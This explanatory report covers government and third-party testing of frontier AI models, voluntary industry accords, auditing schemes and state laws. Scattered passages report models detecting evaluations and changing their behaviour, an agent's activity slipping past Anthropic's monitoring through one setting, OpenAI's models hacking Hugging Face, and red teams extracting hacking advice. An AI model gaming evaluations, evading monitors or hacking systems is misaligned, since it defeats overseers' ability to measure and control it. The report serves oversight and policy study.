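# Why governments test frontier AI models themselves: the case against relying on self-assessment, what testing requires, and whether it changes developers' practice

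## What government testing of AI models is and who does it

Government testing of AI models means that public employees measure what the most capable AI systems can do and how well their safeguards work, instead of relying on reports from developers, the companies that train those systems. The United Kingdom founded the first state body for this work in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. A year later, nine countries and the European Union had formed a network of such institutes. The British and American bodies supply most of the evidence on how this testing works, and neither has any legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

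The British government gave its reasons for testing AI models itself in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers ran their own safety tests, but to no common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some questions also require secret knowledge that only governments hold, such as how to build a weapon.

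### From a principle to a test

Almost everyone agrees that AI models must not help people make weapons, but this principle doesn't specify which weapons it covers, how much help is too much (even a chemistry textbook helps a little), or how to find out whether a model breaks it.

A company's commitment is narrower because it ties a named company to a course of action. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. For example, a developer might promise to withhold any model that gives a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. But the developer still decides what "serious" means, and an outsider cannot tell from the promise whether the company has kept it.

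To measure how much an AI model could help someone carry out a dangerous task, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs what it calls human uplift studies, which Ilott and Leung compare in *Our First Year* to randomised trials in medicine. Researchers might choose a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as the dangerous one, then recruit novices and split them at random into two groups. One group would use the AI model and the internet, the other only the internet, and experts would judge who succeeded. The uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it.

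Suppose, with invented figures, that 14 of 40 people (35%) succeed at a task with the model and 6 of 40 (15%) succeed without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points to about 38, so the model probably helps, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The result also applies only to these novices, this task and this version of the model. Because the task is a harmless substitute, testers still need to argue that the result carries over to building a weapon.

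The study also cannot settle whether 20 points is too many. That is a matter for a legal rule, which imposes a duty and a penalty for breaking it. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, or face a fine. Governments have found setting limits harder than agreeing that they are needed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners accepted that frontier models should not show certain capabilities, including helping with chemical and biological weapons, without suitable protections. Six months later, Ilott and Leung reported that officials were still working out the specific thresholds.

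### Frontier models, capabilities and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier because better ones come out. Researchers can work with a moving definition, but laws need a fixed line, and governments have drawn it in different ways. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a figure that anyone with the training records can check. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) bases its definition only on a model's cyber capabilities. Agencies measure these through a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A model with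 alarming biological capabilities but weak cyber capabilities would fall outside the American definition.

A capability evaluation tests what such a model can do, while a safeguards test examines how well protections such as trained refusals and filters stop a user from getting at that capability. The AI Security Institute's current research list has separate entries for how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks and how effective present protections are at preventing misuse.

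Safeguards make a model's capabilities harder to measure. If a model refuses a tester's request to break into a practice network, the tester learns about its refusals but not whether it has the skill to do it. For this reason, the agreements that the US testing centre signed in May 2026 let developers hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A model's capabilities without safeguards matter even when the public product is well protected, because a thief may steal the model or a user may find wording that gets past its refusals.

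A safeguards test instead starts with the product as users meet it. Testers attack it by hand or with automated tools, which is known as red teaming, and sometimes examine a single filter by itself. Capability and safeguards tests can suggest different levels of risk, because a highly capable model may do little harm while its safeguards hold, and a model without safeguards may be harmless because it knows too little.

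Uplift studies are slow, so UK AISI combines them with quicker methods. Automated benchmarks ask a model hundreds of questions to roughly measure its abilities, and specialists in a particular threat then probe it in depth. Besides misuse, the institute examines whether models can deceive their operators, copy themselves or evade control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said from the start that the institute would not designate any system as "safe", since evaluations may miss the limits of a model's abilities.

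### The testing bodies and their powers

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, and depends on developers' cooperation for the pre-release tests. It is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand over a model, fine one that declines, or block a release. According to its founding paper, it is not responsible for any release decision. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, wrote that the government planned to give the institute a statutory basis, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. The institute still describes itself as a research organisation within the department.

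Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISSI cannot compel, fine or block either. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without needing an agreement, because Z.ai had published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

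ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's description of the arrangement in May 2025. He said companies want a place to go where someone has checked a model, "and we're not going to regulate it". CAISI's remit also includes work other than testing, such as guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its place in the government hierarchy has also become less clear. PBS News' *AP sources* reported in November 2026 that its staff were also answering informally to a White House office.

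The EU AI Office, by contrast, is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has had full enforcement powers. It can demand documents and access to a model for its own evaluation, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. However, a developer does not need the Office's approval to release a model, and the Commission can block one only after release, once it has found a reason to do so.

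The fourth body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a forum for institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has no power over companies, but it develops shared testing methods. It finished its first guidance document in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, public or private, and covers how to choose a test that fits its purpose, make results from different testers comparable, and draw out a model's best performance.

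### From Bletchley to pre-release testing

Companies promised to test their models before governments set up bodies to do so. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that their models would undergo internal and external security testing before release. That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders concluded that powerful AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A group of governments and developers also agreed there that governments should have a part in testing new models before and after release, though the agreement was not legally binding. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time, building on its earlier Frontier AI Taskforce.

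The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to make their testing compatible, and later ran several joint exercises. The Seoul summit in May produced the commitments from 16 companies. In August the American institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in November the international network formed. By then the British institute had evaluated 16 models.

After that, the British and US institutes and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. On 3 June Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The network, until then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, confirmed its present name at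 a meeting in San Diego that December. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* records that its mandate changed as well.

UK AISI has changed less than its change of name suggests. It still studies whether models might evade human control, a concern it has had since its founding paper. The American list of demonstrable risks does not include this concern.

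In 2026 the US government put more emphasis on testing AI models before release. On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before and after a model's public release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The 2 June executive order on frontier models told several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

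This order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency in charge, rather than CAISI, the centre at NIST. They must consult NIST, among other bodies. The United States therefore has two voluntary routes to pre-release testing. CAISI runs the unclassified one, and the NSA has the final say in the classified one, which covers only cyber capabilities.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. It released neither the text nor the testing metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026), and CBS News later reported that the document was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed another voluntary accord. The companies agreed to work with "independent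 auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

### "Super intelligence" in American documents

On the day of that accord, Trump also signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". As Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in the US Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, including a spam filter.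 CAISSI's phrase "commercial SI systems" therefore refers to commercial AI, and not to superintelligence in the ordinary sense of a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds.

The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change the wording of statutes, so American law still uses the term "artificial intelligence". Agencies have followed it unevenly. NIST's general page on AI is now titled "Super intelligence", while CAISSI's page still has a research post about cheating on "AI agent evaluations". The centre was renamed after the order, so it appears as CAISI in documents from before the autumn of 2026, and as the US AI Safety Institute in those from before June 2025.

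## Is a company's own assessment enough?

Developers test their own models and usually publish some of the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as British prime minister, thinks a government should also check. He said in an interview in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that this was the job of democratic institutions.

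His remark combines several arguments. Some support a government tester in particular, while others support only a tester that the developer does not control, or common rules on how to test.

### Principles leave the standard open

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) noted that these closely resemble the principles of medical ethics. He argued that medicine can work from such general statements because it has four things AI development lacks. First, doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, while a company's main duty is to its shareholders. Second, over its long history, the medical profession has set out what a good doctor does. Third, medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and other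 proven ways of turning a principle into a decision about a particular case. Fourth, legal and professional bodies can hold doctors to account.

The third gap matters most for testing. Words such as "fair" have several reasonable meanings, and each leads to different requirements, so companies can all commit to fairness without agreeing on what to do. Mittelstadt adds that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the technical requirements that someone later derives from it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification.

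His examples don't all carry over to frontier models. People disagree deeply about what fairness means, but disputes over whether a model helps with weapons are mostly about thresholds. The law has also changed since 2019, and the EU AI Act now supplies some of the accountability he found missing. His argument also isn't a reason to prefer government testers, because a public team must also decide what counts as serious help with a weapon and defend its choice. But it does show that a company's signature under a principle shouldn't be treated as evidence about its models.

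### The developer's stake in the result

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model may have to delay the release, pay for better safeguards or let a rival get ahead. If it misses the danger, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought its product. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report about such pressure at OpenAI. Staff raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face, over which OpenAI now faces a class action. According to company emails, executives had pushed for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

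Developers also have reasons to assess their own models honestly. Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and in April 2026 the company held back its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to suspect a company's results, but someone without that conflict has to repeat the measurements to find out how far off the results are.

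In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions for the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment that randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers re-measured a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

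Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. The true figure was 59%, so at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit were falsely reported as compliant. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors knew what result their customers needed. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

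This is the best evidence that who chooses and pays the assessor affects the findings. The researchers changed several things at once, though, so the trial does not show which had the largest effect. It also tested private auditors working under public rules rather than a government laboratory.

The Gujarat trial differs from AI testing in two ways. First, an auditor in Gujarat put an instrument in a chimney and compared the reading with a legal limit, so a false report was a lie that a second visit could expose. AI testers have no such instrument and mostly no such limit. A tester who wants a reassuring result can get one without lying, by trying a little less hard to bring out the model's abilities, and this kind of bias would be harder to catch. Second, emissions fell in Gujarat under a regulator that could close a plant, so an honest report had consequences. UK AISI and CAISI can't stop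 a company from doing anything. The trial therefore supports the claim that independent assessors report more accurately, but it is much weaker evidence of how a company responds to an accurate report from a body without powers.

### What outsiders cannot see or compare

A system card covers only the tests that the developer chose to run and publish. If it omits help with radiological weapons, for example, readers cannot tell whether the developer ran no test, ran a weak one, or left out a result it disliked. An outside assessor does not necessarily solve this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

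A government team that picks its own tests isn't limited to those the developer chose. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star, even though the developers have their own safety teams. Its red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. An attacker may therefore be able to achieve more than a developer's own report describes. These findings are only weak evidence of carelessness, because skilled attackers with enough time find flaws in almost any software, and the developers may have known that their safeguards were imperfect.

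Government testing leaves part of this problem in place. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. The public cannot check those findings any more than it can check a company's own, although UK AISI, unlike the company, has no product to sell.

Comparing two companies' results is harder still, even when both are truthful. Suppose two companies have identical models that succeed at each hacking task in 20% of attempts. One company allows a single attempt at each task and reports a success rate of 20%. The other allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, it reports a success rate of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A reader who saw only the headline numbers would think the second company's model far more dangerous.

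This is the weakest argument for a government tester, because a shared standard for running and reporting tests would fix most of the problem, and companies could apply it themselves. A single outside team can still help by running the same test in the same way on every company's models, without having to write down every detail first.

### Threats that need secret knowledge

Knowing where real weapons programmes got stuck helps in judging whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. States keep that knowledge secret because it could help others build weapons, which is also why they worry about the model. UK AISI recruits some of its roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be a top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

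Governments could give a few company employees security clearances and let them run the tests. That might be enough for some threats, but it would spread secrets among people with private employers and would not remove the conflict of interest. The need for classified knowledge is therefore the clearest argument for a government tester rather than just an independent one. But it applies only to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and some kinds of cyber attack. It gives a government no advantage in judging, for example, whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions. Outsiders also can't check how much classified knowledge improves the tests, because nobody can publish a comparison of tests with and without it.

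### How companies have kept earlier promises

If self-assessment worked well, outsiders should be able to confirm that companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to do this for the 2023 White House commitments, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company ran external red teaming, and searched each company's public documents for evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. This is moderate agreement, because about half of the final marks were positive and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half of the time. The researchers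 attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9%, but its company scores average 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red teaming across all the risks named in the commitments. They were also the only ones with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, namely their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

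A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a promise, but the company may have kept it without saying so. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and describing security in detail may help a thief. On the other hand, the scoring was generous where proof existed. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed anything, since a company could earn marks for things it would have done anyway. Their figures are best read as showing that the public could verify about half of what companies had promised, nearly a year and a half after the first ones signed.

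The Seoul commitments of 2024 asked companies to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they were willing to accept. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and a company's practice could be better or worse than its framework. But unless a company states its limit on risk, neither it nor anyone else can tell when it has exceeded that limit.

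### Boeing and Volkswagen

Critics of self-assessment often bring up two industrial scandals, and they support different conclusions.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, airlines' pilot manuals did not mention the software. A congressional investigation also found a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did the FAA's checking reported potential "undue pressure".

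Frontier AI has less outside control than Boeing had. The FAA wrote the standards, could refuse a certificate and eventually grounded the MAX, while an American AI developer needs no certificate at all. The comparison understates the problem in this respect, but it also exaggerates how often delegation fails, because people picked the MAX for its bad ending. The MAX shows that delegation can hide a fatal flaw, but the FAA has also delegated checks on many other airliners, which very rarely crash. Congress seems to have drawn the same conclusion, since in 2020 it tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated staff but kept the system. Air crashes are also obvious and leave flight recorders behind, whereas investigators may never trace a biological attack to the model that helped to plan it.

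Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only during one. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Official tests missed it for years because Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what those tests involved. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments into a few cars and driving them on ordinary roads. US regulators announced the violation in September 2015.

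*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent AI models also detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem. But Volkswagen's employees wrote the cheat on purpose, and regulators could measure the cars' emissions against a fixed legal limit. A model may pick up the habit in training without anyone intending it, and then the developer's own test results are misleading too. Government tests were among those that failed to catch Volkswagen, so the case is a better argument for varied tests that the maker can't predict, whoever runs them, than for government testing as such.

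### The case for relying on developers

Developers know things about their models that an outside tester won't learn in a few weeks. They chose the training data, can examine the model at every stage of training, and can repeat a test whenever the model changes. UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their best models. A model can also do damage before its release if someone steals it or if it breaks out of a test environment, and a government team that first sees it shortly before launch is too late to prevent that. Wang and colleagues, despite giving companies low scores, accept that voluntary measures also give companies useful freedom to try different methods, aim at something other than legal protection, and follow one approach across several countries.

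President Trump made a simpler version of the argument in September 2026, when he told reporters that the models are very complex and that it is hard for somebody to come in and get into them. But UK AISI's record is evidence that outsiders can do useful work, at least when the developer gives them access. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

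The other points are sound, but they are reasons for developers to test, which Sunak and other supporters of government testing also want. The case for relying on developers alone needs an example of an industry in which self-assessment protects the public, and the best one is probably American car safety.

Since the 1960s, US carmakers have certified their own vehicles. They declare that each new model meets the federal safety standards and start selling it, with no approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency buys some cars from dealers and runs crash tests and other tests on them. If a car fails, the agency can order a recall and seek fines. Carmakers don't know which models it will pick, so they have reason to be careful with all of them, and the agency needs to test only a fraction of the market.

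Carmakers assess their own cars under the threat of government checks and recalls, but American AI policy has copied only the self-assessment. Car safety standards set measurable limits, such as the force on a dummy's chest in a crash, while AI companies' promises mostly leave the limits to the companies. The car safety agency can buy a complete car without asking the manufacturer, whereas an AI tester can pay for public access to a chatbot but needs the developer's permission to see the version without safeguards. A developer can take a model on its own servers offline within minutes, much faster than a carmaker can recall a million cars, but it can't get a model back once it has published the weights. Carmakers sell hundreds of models, so spot checks save a great deal of work, whereas a public team could plausibly test every frontier AI model.

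### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The United States has nevertheless moved towards company self-policing. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the voluntary accord that introduced "independent auditors". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses the accord's other name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

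Its text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, sets out four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team must check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator must independently check both points. An independent committee of the company's board must oversee the work and receive the reports.

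In principle, this goes further than pure self-assessment, because someone outside the company examines the controls. But the auditor's task is to find out whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer designs a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with a weapon. An honest auditor measures 90% and reports that the control works. The auditor is not asked whether the public should accept the other 10%. Mittelstadt's objection applies here almost unchanged, seven years after he made it.

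Companies also appear to be free to pick their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore review controls that its own firm had helped to design. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor complains that without rules, firms that do the work properly lose business to firms that don't. Both sell audits and would profit from stricter requirements, so their opinions deserve less weight, but the Gujarat trial independently supports their concern. Letting plants choose and pay their auditors caused the harm there, and the remedy combined random assignment,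 central payment, repeat measurements and a reward for accuracy, none of which the accord includes.

It has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding". The administration has since added some pressure through a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which told the companies in October to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee.

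These dates address one weakness of the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start, which is fair if Congress or the companies build on it, for instance by letting someone else assign the auditors. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, doubts that anything short of legal liability and regulation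 will reduce the risks, because developers are racing one another and the public bears the consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary company commitments as the weakest design, though he was the only rater and used his own framework.

The accord gives government testers no role, so government testing of a signatory's models still depends on separate agreements, which are also voluntary.

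## Choosing between government testers, private auditors and checked disclosure

A government that distrusts developers' own tests does not have to run the tests itself. It could make developers hire auditors and regulate those auditors, as governments do for most companies' accounts. It could also make developers publish how they manage risk, and punish those that don't do what they published. Both ideas have supporters in AI policy, and some American states have begun to write them into law.

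### Private auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and compare the developers' practices with outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. A company might protect its public chatbot well but let its staff use a riskier version, or leave the model's weights easy to steal.

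How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor saw, so Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels":

- At level 1, the auditor spends a few weeks testing one system remotely and reads a limited set of internal documents. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but the auditor takes the company's word for most other things.
- At level 2, the auditor spends months on the company, interviews staff, repeats some of its internal tests and checks that customers are using the same model. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a determined cover-up.
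- At level 3, several auditors have full access for years, including to records of computing use that would reveal a secret training run. Someone other than the company pays them.
- At level 4, the auditors allow for a company that is actively trying to cheat. They inspect hardware and arrive unannounced, and their findings could support a treaty between the United States and China.

When the paper came out in January 2026, only level 1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Level 2 audits of all six companies that signed the September accord would therefore start at about $6 million. The companies could easily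 afford this but would have more trouble finding skilled auditors.

The levels depend on the tester's access and effort, not on who employs the tester. A government team that tests one unreleased model for a few weeks is also close to level 1 and learns little about the rest of the company.

Brundage and colleagues credit UK AISI and CAISI with finding problems that developers then fixed before release. But they warn against relying mainly on governments, most of which struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. They also don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI, and governments already make and enforce the rules. Private auditors need the same scarce specialists, even if they can pay them more, which weakens the point about expertise. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, which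 would gain business from the plan.

Financial auditing, the closest model for this plan, failed to prevent the accounting scandals that brought down the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues see such failures as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI could be even more dependent, because they would have only a handful of potential clients. The paper's remedy is an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

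### Assessors inside the company

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call for independent assessors to work in developers' offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. The assessors would mainly examine how a company uses AI agents internally, which a test of a finished product does not cover.

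Two trials of this idea took place in 2026. In March, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting relabeled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Anthropic fixed another flaw, which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of hearing about it. A tester with access only to the finished model would have had little chance of finding either flaw.

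METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had hacked Hugging Face. They could not run the model involved, and OpenAI had the right to remove most non-public information from their report. The heads of both companies have since promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have.

Under the proposal, assessors would first take a serious finding to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body if the response was inadequate. In a later version of the procedure, they would also report to the government, but only in exceptional cases, such as a possible breach of the law, an imminent threat to safety or a grave problem that the company had failed to fix. For now, Charnock and colleagues recommend ending the procedure with the board, because companies may refuse to take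 part voluntarily if assessors can report them to the authorities. Individual assessors would still have whistleblower protection.

Charnock and colleagues note that other dangerous industries already have inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not kill animals for food without a federal inspector present. But those inspectors are public employees with legal powers. Embedded AI assessors would also work on site but would lack those powers, and the public might not hear of a danger while the company's managers and board discussed it. The quarterly public reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend would reduce this problem, although companies could still redact sensitive details.

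### California's "trust but verify"

California leaves most of the testing to companies but holds them legally responsible for what they publish. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models, and then set up a working group to develop a new policy (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the Brookings Institution, the law requires developers of the largest models to produce safety frameworks, report incidents, set up internal governance and protect whistleblowers.

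Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Legislating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave the public in danger. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own methods of managing risk but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better laws.

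The law relies much more on trust than on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If a company promised to test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, then skipped one, it would break the law and risk a fine of up to $1 million, but the state would probably find out only if someone revealed it. Winshell reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

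Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly agree. They call SB 53 a critical first step but write that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors to their report now have a stake in the outcome. Since working on it, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

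States have since started to combine disclosure with auditing. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires major frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In September California created a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and a register of AI auditors with independence standards, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The verification scheme is voluntary (Telecompaper, *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*). In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial there.

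### Comparing the designs

| | Government testers | Private auditors | Checked disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Voluntary in the UK and US; the EU can demand it | Set by contract, from remote testing to a desk in the office | Published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers |
| **Expertise** | Classified knowledge, but specialists are hard to hire | Higher pay and experience of several companies, but few qualified people | Mostly the developer's own |
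| **Incentives** | No product to sell, but exposed to political pressure | Reason to please the client, if the client chooses and pays | The developer sets the standard it must meet |
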